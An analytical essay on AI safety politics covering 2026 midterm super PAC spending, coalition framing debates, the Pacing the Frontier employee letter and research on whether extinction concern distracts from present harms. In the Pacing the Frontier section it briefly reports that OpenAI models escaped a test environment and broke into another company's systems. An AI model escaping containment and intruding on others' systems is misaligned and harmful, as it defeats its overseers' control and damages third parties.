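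But showing that a party's policy raises the risk is difficult. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The draft would have made the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it because of the override. Leicht liked it and thinks its safety gains were real, though he admits it probably wouldn't have passed. People equally worried about AI can therefore disagree about whether overriding state laws is dangerous, and the answer depends on what the federal law contains. For now, this is a reason to judge individual bills rather than parties.

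### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, was the first large AI group to enter the midterm elections. Super PACs are American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The group wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave it $25 million.

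Public First, a rival network that wants stricter safeguards, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, so the company was formally funding advocacy without endorsing anyone. The restriction has less effect in practice, because each dollar Anthropic contributes to a nonprofit's running costs can free another donor's dollar for campaigning.

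Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The effective altruists who complained about silence had recommended something close to this, with open partisans on each side working toward a shared aim.

The biggest fight came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had been the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and safety-minded super PACs spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Public First's Democratic arm supplied over $13 million of this, and DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people with links to effective altruism, supplied another $2.5 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores by about four points.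 In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

The contest closely resembles the wasted $20 million in Alexander's dialogue, though the safety donors controlled only their own share of the money. It gives a rough figure for how strongly opponents react to political money, which is needed to calculate the value of campaigning. According to Transformer, Leading the Future's attack provoked a backlash that raised support for Bores, so each dollar against him was followed by more than two dollars for him. But this shows only how safety donors reacted to the industry in one race. The industry might react more or less strongly to a campaign that safety donors started.

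Nobody knows how much the money changed the vote. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and at 31% the day before the vote. But the attack had also made him nationally known, and Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

Both networks held back after June. By late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including more than $21 million on Bores's race, but only about 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected strongly after the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, Leading the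 Future's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he wouldn't give again.

Two other groups opposed candidates they considered too friendly to the AI industry. Tomorrow Together has a leader from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions. Gage calls them AI populists and distinguishes them from the safety movement because they care mainly about who controls AI. The table combines Gage's results for these two groups with NDTV Profit's results for the two networks. The networks' spending figures include spending that federal records don't show.

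| Group | Spending | Result in November 2026 | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled | Most were in safe seats |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Not given | All 11 of their targets lost | All but one of the targets were Republicans |

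Win rates are a poor guide to how well Leading the Future and Public First did, though Leading the Future's was much higher. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows why using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modelled. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A network can reward its allies and raise its average by giving small sums to people who will win anyway. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. It spent $4.8 million on one of them, backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

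Public First's figures need a correction in the other direction. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, according to Gage, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans of every kind were losing, so the defeats of Public First's Republicans are weak evidence of whether voters punished or rewarded them for their views on AI. The perfect record of the two populist groups is weak evidence for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, welcomed the results, but its newsletter, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also says that it is unclear how strongly AI influenced the congressional elections.

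### How far the norm held, and what it cost to leave it

Avoiding politics altogether is no longer the practice of everyone who takes the risk from AI seriously. Safety-minded donors didn't just resist a richer opponent, either. Super PACs on the side of regulation, the populist groups included, spent $44.4 million on federal races by 6 November, Gage reports from federal records, against $27.9 million for those on the industry's side. (Andreessen and Horowitz alone contributed $116 million over the cycle, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, so the industry's allies had far more money in the election than the AI committees' records show.)

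Public First still tried to avoid siding with a party, and disagreements over AI did not always follow party lines. In one Florida district, Public First backed a Republican against Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. So at least in 2026, a donor who cared only about AI had reasons to support candidates in both parties.

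Safety advocates were less consistent about keeping quiet on unrelated issues. Leicht describes an advertising campaign against Trahan over the Great American AI Act by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to Public First. The advertisements left out what the bill would have done for safety. They linked its override of state laws to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The group was trying to hold together a very broad alliance, from child-safety campaigners to unions, most of which would never have traded state laws for rules on advanced AI. The campaign is an example of what Yudkowsky described as treating arguments as soldiers, and Trahan had just proposed the sort of federal law that safety advocates say they want. Leicht fears that politicians who notice will hesitate to propose another.

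He also thinks that large, visible sums rouse opponents and have already made some candidates avoid the subject of AI. In his speech, Lasher treated a committee that wanted stricter rules and one that wanted lighter rules alike, as big companies trying to buy a seat. An expert who comes to his office next year to explain why a safety test matters will have to overcome that impression, even if she has never made a political donation.

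Campaigning also reduced openness. In Colorado, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. Latino Victory Fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel, who had worked on the state's AI law, and $1 million against his opponent in the Democratic primary. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that neither group publicly disclosed the transfer before Rutinel won. It was legal, and Public First says that Latino Victory Fund chose the advertisements. But voters couldn't know that the money came from people concerned about AI. This is worse than the unequal influence Lechterman worries about, because people can't argue against a donor they don't know about.

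On the other hand, Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, will both sit in the next House of Representatives after campaigns supported by Public First. No amount of alignment research could have put two legislators with detailed knowledge of the subject in Congress. It is less clear how much credit the donors deserve. Rutinel had been the favourite on Kalshi to win his primary since December, and if he would have won anyway, the $2 million achieved little.

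The election left Public First with mostly Democratic allies, though it had sought allies in both parties. That was largely bad luck, but a cautious group could have foreseen it, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Its remaining Republican allies matter more than their number suggests. As a Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the vote, an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won control of Congress, but they will almost certainly need some Republican votes to reach 60. They will also need the signature of a president who wants to override the state laws that Rutinel and Wiener wrote.

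## Do political framings split coalitions?

An American AI law needs votes from both parties, so a campaign that alienates one party can fail no matter how many supporters it wins in the other. Some defenders of technical prioritization therefore advise people to describe the danger from AI as an engineering problem that threatens everyone, and to say little about corporate power or economic interests.

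The reasoning has four premises:

1. Reducing the risk requires a broad coalition.
2. Political framings, which present the risk as the result of power, interests or ideology, drive some members of the coalition away.
3. Technical framings don't drive members away.
4. The members that a political framing loses matter more than the ones it attracts.

Few people dispute the first premise for binding laws. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on whom a campaign gains and loses. Suppose a technical framing would win over 42 Democratic senators and 20 Republicans, and an attack on corporate power would win over 50 Democrats and 9 Republicans. The bill needs 60 votes, so it would pass with the technical framing, which wins 62, and fail with the attack, which wins 59. If the attack won over one more Republican, the bill would pass with either framing.

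A legislative coalition may need 60 Senate votes, while a coalition of researchers suffers when capable people stay away or colleagues stop working together. A phrase that offends academics may mean nothing to voters, so splits among researchers and splits among voters need separate evidence.

### Recruits and colleagues

Alexander made the case about recruits in the second part of his Slate Star Codex post. He had mixed views on open borders, and effective altruists who mocked its opponents put him off. Only 7% of Americans fully supported open borders, so the mockery covered most potential recruits. He added that if a movement takes positions on enough issues, almost anyone will disagree with at least one of them. For example, if four in five potential recruits agree with each of five positions, and their views on each are independent, only about a third agree with all five. In practice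 opinions are correlated, so a movement that took five standard left-wing positions would keep more than a third, but nearly all of them would be on the left.

Alexander's evidence was mostly anecdotal. After the organisers of an effective altruist conference advertised vegetarian meals and then added meat at the last moment, several people threatened to leave the movement, though he didn't know whether any did. He also mentioned that some people wanted effective altruism to distance itself from AI risk because the subject seemed weird, and he agreed that its supporters should be fairly quiet about it in public. So in 2015 a technical cause was itself putting off recruits, which counts against the third premise.

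Political criticism can also divide people who already work together. Torres had called some longtermist reasoning a form of white supremacy, using the term in an academic sense to mean a system in which white people keep the advantages of colonialism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of the Cambridge centre, objected in a comment under Belfield's *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*. He wrote that most people hear something much worse in the phrase, and that anyone who disagreed on the substance was then suspected of closing ranks. He said this approach "salts the earth for engagement". Torres disputed parts of his account.

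Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed with much of the political point, however. He thought that a community drawn mostly from elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area would miss important values and lack legitimacy if it tried to shape the long-term future by itself. He feared that Torres was making this harder to change by alienating people from other backgrounds and strengthening those who saw no problem. He objected to accusations of bad faith, which a critic can avoid while still writing about power. The split wasn't complete, since Beard, who worked at the same centre, later wrote a history of the field with Torres.

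In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) cover 29 areas of AI research that might help prevent human extinction. They also describe social conditions that would make extinction more likely. One is a breakdown in discussion of the risk, which could happen if arguments about it became tightly linked to political ideologies. Their example is climate change, on which Americans' beliefs strongly follow their party. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Politicization could therefore make researchers less candid even if none left.

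They chose to focus on extinction partly because nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They left out futures in which humanity survives but does badly, partly to avoid a debate about what counts as doing badly. This applies the coalition argument to the choice of subject.

Critch and Krueger don't treat every political cause as politicization. Their list of dangerous social conditions also includes races between developers and the economic displacement of people by AI. In one scenario, companies that run without humans come to produce and trade mostly among themselves. People then have nothing to bargain with when the companies' use of resources, or their waste, threatens human survival. A trade unionist could describe this scenario, which appears in a technical research agenda, as a loss of workers' power. Critch and Krueger worry about discussions in which a person's party predicts her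 view of the risk, and they admit that none of their 29 research areas would prevent that.

### Ozone and climate change

People who want to keep AI out of party politics sometimes cite the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and in 1988 the US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, with the support of Ronald Reagan, a Republican president. Campaigners had presented the problem as both technical and clearly moral.

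The politics of climate change started in much the same way. Scientists explained the mechanism, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to act against the greenhouse effect. In 1997 Gallup found that nearly half of Democrats, and a similar share of Republicans, thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

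The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. Its author says that fossil-fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars making climate change look like a left-wing hobby, because carbon taxes and limits on drilling would hurt them. The remedies also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists then took up every other cause, which, the author says, confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate change was one item in a package. The explanation is plausible, but the author offers no study to support it, and most of it concerns industry opposition and the remedies themselves, which campaigners couldn't have changed with better framing.

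The CFC and fossil fuel industries differed more than the framings did. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which were a minor part of their business. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation but supported international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, whole regions depend on them for income, and in the 1990s the alternatives cost far more. In July 1997, before opinion on climate science had divided by party, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

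The ozone debate was not especially polite either. Manufacturers lobbied against the rules for years, and Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. We can't tell from two cases how much each factor mattered, and the ozone hole was also much easier to see on a map than a gradual rise in temperature. But campaigners described both problems in scientific and moral terms, and only climate change became a party issue, so framing probably explains less of the difference than costs and substitutes do.

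If so, the ozone case is better evidence for doing technical work than for using technical language. Chemists made regulation cheap by developing replacements for CFCs. If alignment researchers found a method that made powerful AI systems safe at little cost, companies would have less reason to fight a law requiring it. But a company that halted development would have nothing to sell in place of the next model, so companies will resist a halt whether its supporters talk about engineering or about greed.

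### Experiments on wording and party cues

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, which history can't. In 2010 David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber reported studies in which 898 Americans chose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which cost more to cover its carbon emissions. Some participants read that the extra charge was a tax, and others read that it was an offset. The label made no difference to Democrats, but Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the charge when it was called a tax.

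Four years later, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay ran an experiment in which participants read the same scientific estimate of future warming with different proposed solutions. When the solution was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate, and when it relied on the free market, 55% did. The solution made no difference to Democrats. Each of Campbell and Kay's experiments had fewer than 200 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

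These results partly support the second premise, since a word or remedy that sounds like the other party's programme can reduce support and even make people doubt the science. But neither study compares a technical framing with a political one. An offset is no more technical than a tax, and a market solution is as much a political choice as a regulation. The experiments suggest that advocates should pay more attention to which party's programme a proposal resembles than to whether it mentions politics.

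Party leaders' statements may matter more than either. In studies of welfare policy that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal and conservative students judged a policy by its content when they did not know the parties' positions. Once they learned where their party stood, they mostly adopted its position whatever the policy contained. But in two experiments that the political scientist John Bullock reported in 2011, people who received substantial information about a policy responded to it at least as much as to party cues. None of these experiments dealt with AI, but they suggest that a Republican president's opposition to AI rules could move Republican voters more than safety researchers' choice of words, particularly voters who know little about the rules.

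### Where the parties agree about AI

American voters in both parties worry about AI, but Democrats are now more worried than Republicans, the reverse of 2023. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports answers to the same question for every year since 2021. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% over those three years, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved.

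Safety advocates' language probably didn't cause the partisan shift in concern about AI, because most voters have heard little of it. The shift fits the change of president better, since Republicans were the more worried party under Joe Biden and Democrats became so after Donald Trump returned. People may be more afraid of a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives this some support. In March 2025, two months after Trump's return, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and Democrats were less trusting. Trump's resistance to new rules could also explain the shift, and the polls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

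Some people in AI safety go further and expect the subject to become partisan whatever they say, because more voters are paying attention and each party needs ways to distinguish itself. Gun control is a possible precedent. Americans discussed it largely as a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when new leaders took over the National Rifle Association and turned the organization into a campaign for gun rights. If AI is going the same way, careful language can only delay the split, and advocates should use the delay to get laws passed before the parties settle on opposing positions.

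The parties are still fairly close on regulation itself. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, polled a nationally representative sample in April 2025 and found that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after controlling for ideology, age and other characteristics. However, controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) covers a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) each report on about 1,000 voters, the second only in Georgia. The table also includes an Associated Press-NORC poll from Los Angeles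 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, from Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | April 2025 | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
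| Government should certify AI systems | Summer 2025 | 81% | 84% | RCR Wireless |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | Late 2025 | 81% | 74% | Common Dreams |
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |
| AI is developing too fast | Autumn 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
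| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | October 2026 | 82% | 61% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Opposed to more AI data centres (Georgia) | October 2026 | 79% | 47% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

The rows don't form a trend, because the questions and samples differ, but they do show that the gap between the parties depends heavily on the subject. The parties hardly differ on government certification, which sounds technical but would give officials real power over companies. They are also close on the statement about the influence of large technology companies, the most obviously political one in the table. The gap is much wider on the speed of AI development, though that question mentions no one to blame.

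This is evidence against the second premise as a general rule, at least for voters, but it isn't conclusive. Demand Progress campaigns against the technology industry, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Demand Progress also used the results to urge Democratic leaders in Congress to fight Republicans over state AI laws. So one party can still use a view against the other even when most voters in both parties share it, depending on who promotes it.

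Legislators sometimes agree on a policy without sharing a framing. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's spending bill. According to Eichen and colleagues, 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium, as had state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. Some opponents probably cared about the powers of the states and others about the risks of AI, but they didn't have to agree on the danger to want the moratorium removed.

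### Allies that a narrow framing loses

The third premise has a weakness that defenders often overlook, since people can also stay away from a cause because it ignores what worries them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, in a city with a long history of large protests. It also cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles.

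Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres bring people to protests. He thinks a cause as abstract as AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it allies with groups that have members to mobilise. John Sherman, another organiser, wants advocates to start with what people already fear and then lead them to extinction risk.

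Sherman's career shows one danger of this approach. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Leicht worries that a movement trying to address everybody's concerns will drop extinction risk from its demands. The advertisements against Trahan's bill give that worry some support.

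The evidence on both sides comes mainly from people with strong views about strategy, and nobody seems to have tested the two approaches in comparable places. Polls give a partial answer. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agree on both. A campaign that took up jobs would have little reason to fear losing Republican voters. A campaign against new data centres would have more reason to, since 79% of Georgia's Democrats opposed building more of them but only 47% of its Republicans did.

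*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that supporters of AI safety should limit their politics to that cause and keep their opinions on housing, immigration and the Middle East to themselves. It accepts that AI safety is political, since supporters want governments to restrict computing power, hold very rich companies liable and sign treaties with rivals. But an astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would seem less believable if she also posted all day about zoning.

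The rule is sensible, and it allows much of what the critics want. People can still explain how investors and rival governments push companies to take risks, because that pressure is part of the danger they are describing. Job loss is a harder case because it looks like a separate cause if the only danger is a misaligned system, but not if Critch and Krueger are right that people who lose their economic role also lose the power to protect themselves.

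One reader of the essay argued that avoiding the left had already harmed the community. People worried about AI went to work for the companies building it, the reader said, and would have been warier of commercial motives if they had belonged to a left-wing movement. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam and so rejects the idea that it is powerful enough to be dangerous, and pointed to Republicans who do worry about AI, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. The author was concerned about losing votes in Congress, while the reader was concerned about what safety researchers fail to notice when nobody around them distrusts companies.

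### Pacing the Frontier

Open letters give some idea of what different people will agree to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing more powerful AI models. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. Two months later another group published a 22-word statement about the risk of extinction that did not call for a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed it, but nobody from Meta did.

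In October 2025 the institute made a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, told CBS News that he had written to the heads of the major American AI companies but didn't expect them to sign. The demand was too strong for the companies but drew support from both ends of American politics, including Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. It is therefore hard to say in general which wording produces the broader coalition.

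*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, shows how widely a narrow demand can win support inside the industry. The signatories warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that the pace of progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the request came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

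The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Press accounts don't name Altman or Hassabis among the prominent signatories, though OpenAI endorsed the letter and Altman had said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk's company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

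The letter drew support from several companies, but the share of employees who signed varied. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Thezvi credits the wording for the support the letter did get. The letter distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, used "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and did not specify how large the danger was.

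Nate Soares objected that "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of models that sometimes break out of a test, while many signatories had in mind machines that could replace humanity. The vagueness let people with very different fears sign the same text, but it also means their signatures don't show how much danger they see. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and defended it as necessary for wide support.

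The letter is less apolitical than its tone suggests. Its signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the causes objection. More than a thousand employees of the companies in question signed it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming economic causes drives technical people away. However, they didn't blame anyone for the pressure or propose anything that would reduce any company's power.

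Blame doesn't always put employees off either. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter earlier in the year urging their companies to resist pressure from the American military over how it could use their models. The first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* had 521 people from those two companies, and the 190 later signatories could have raised that to at most 711. The comparison is rough, because the military letter concerned an immediate dispute and its rules for signing may have differed. It still makes it hard to argue that AI researchers will only support causes that sound technical.

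Technical subjects can divide the same companies. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Anthropic was absent from a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison reports that Anthropic published its own position three days later, warning about cyberattacks and authoritarian governments.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, connected the AI employees' letter to a proposed "kill switch" bill. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing. They went further than the employees, saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The Trump administration, however, had argued that international AI governance would hold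 the United States back against China, and in the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted their country to act independently of others on AI. The employees had chosen their words carefully, but they were still asking for an international effort, which was the part most likely to lose them Republican support.

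## Does concern about extinction take attention from present harms?

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, some of its critics also wanted to restrain AI companies. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms that the industry was already causing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Their complaint, the distraction objection, contains at least three claims:

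- people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms;
- legislators and regulators who hear about it do less about present harms;
- donors, and people choosing careers, move from present harms to extinction.

Concern about extinction could reduce the public attention, legislative time or funding given to present harms without reducing the other two. Voters might stay just as angry about software that rejects qualified job applicants while a committee spends its only free week on runaway AI. Or the committee might pass a good law on hiring software, but the group that would have sued employers under it closes because its main donor now funds alignment research.

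All three claims also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms, and now runs 300, 90 about extinction and 210 about present harms. It runs more articles on present harms than before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 70%. Neither change shows whether extinction was a distraction, because we don't know how many articles on present harms the paper would have run if it had not covered extinction.

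### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on the first claim. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential harms, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

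The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

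One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so a few would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, which they ran partly to check the first two, the ratings were 0.11 points higher. The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, so a large reduction is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a replication.

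Ratings also measure distraction imperfectly, because a person with limited time can still give every danger a ten. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked outcomes, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

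The article's title is therefore a little too strong. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. Some defenders go well beyond that. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the whole distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, draws the better conclusion that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

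Extinction may not interest most people enough to displace other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and, like Seismic's poll, ranked existential risk last, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears in their own words. The fear of fewer jobs came up 144 times, of AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, and of bias 26 times. Concern about extinction therefore probably doesn't draw attention from jobs, but it may draw attention from bias. Hoes and Gilardi treated immediate harms as a single category, which could hide a fall in concern about one of them.

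Longer exposure can change people's minds much more. At a Harvard event on extinction risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, and the reported results cover only extinction, so they can't show whether people became less worried about other things.

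### What legislators do

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the objection from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Most of them are academic philosophers, though Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
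- technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation;
- companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future systems.

A second premise states that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the worry about extinction and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Technology executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks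 from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

These examples show that politicians did not stop caring about present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them without the concern about extinction. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, but legislators had already spent time on it. The reconstruction also makes the objection too easy to defeat, because its second premise relies on all four effects together, while a critic could rely on the fourth alone. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which on some views would do nothing to reduce extinction risk.

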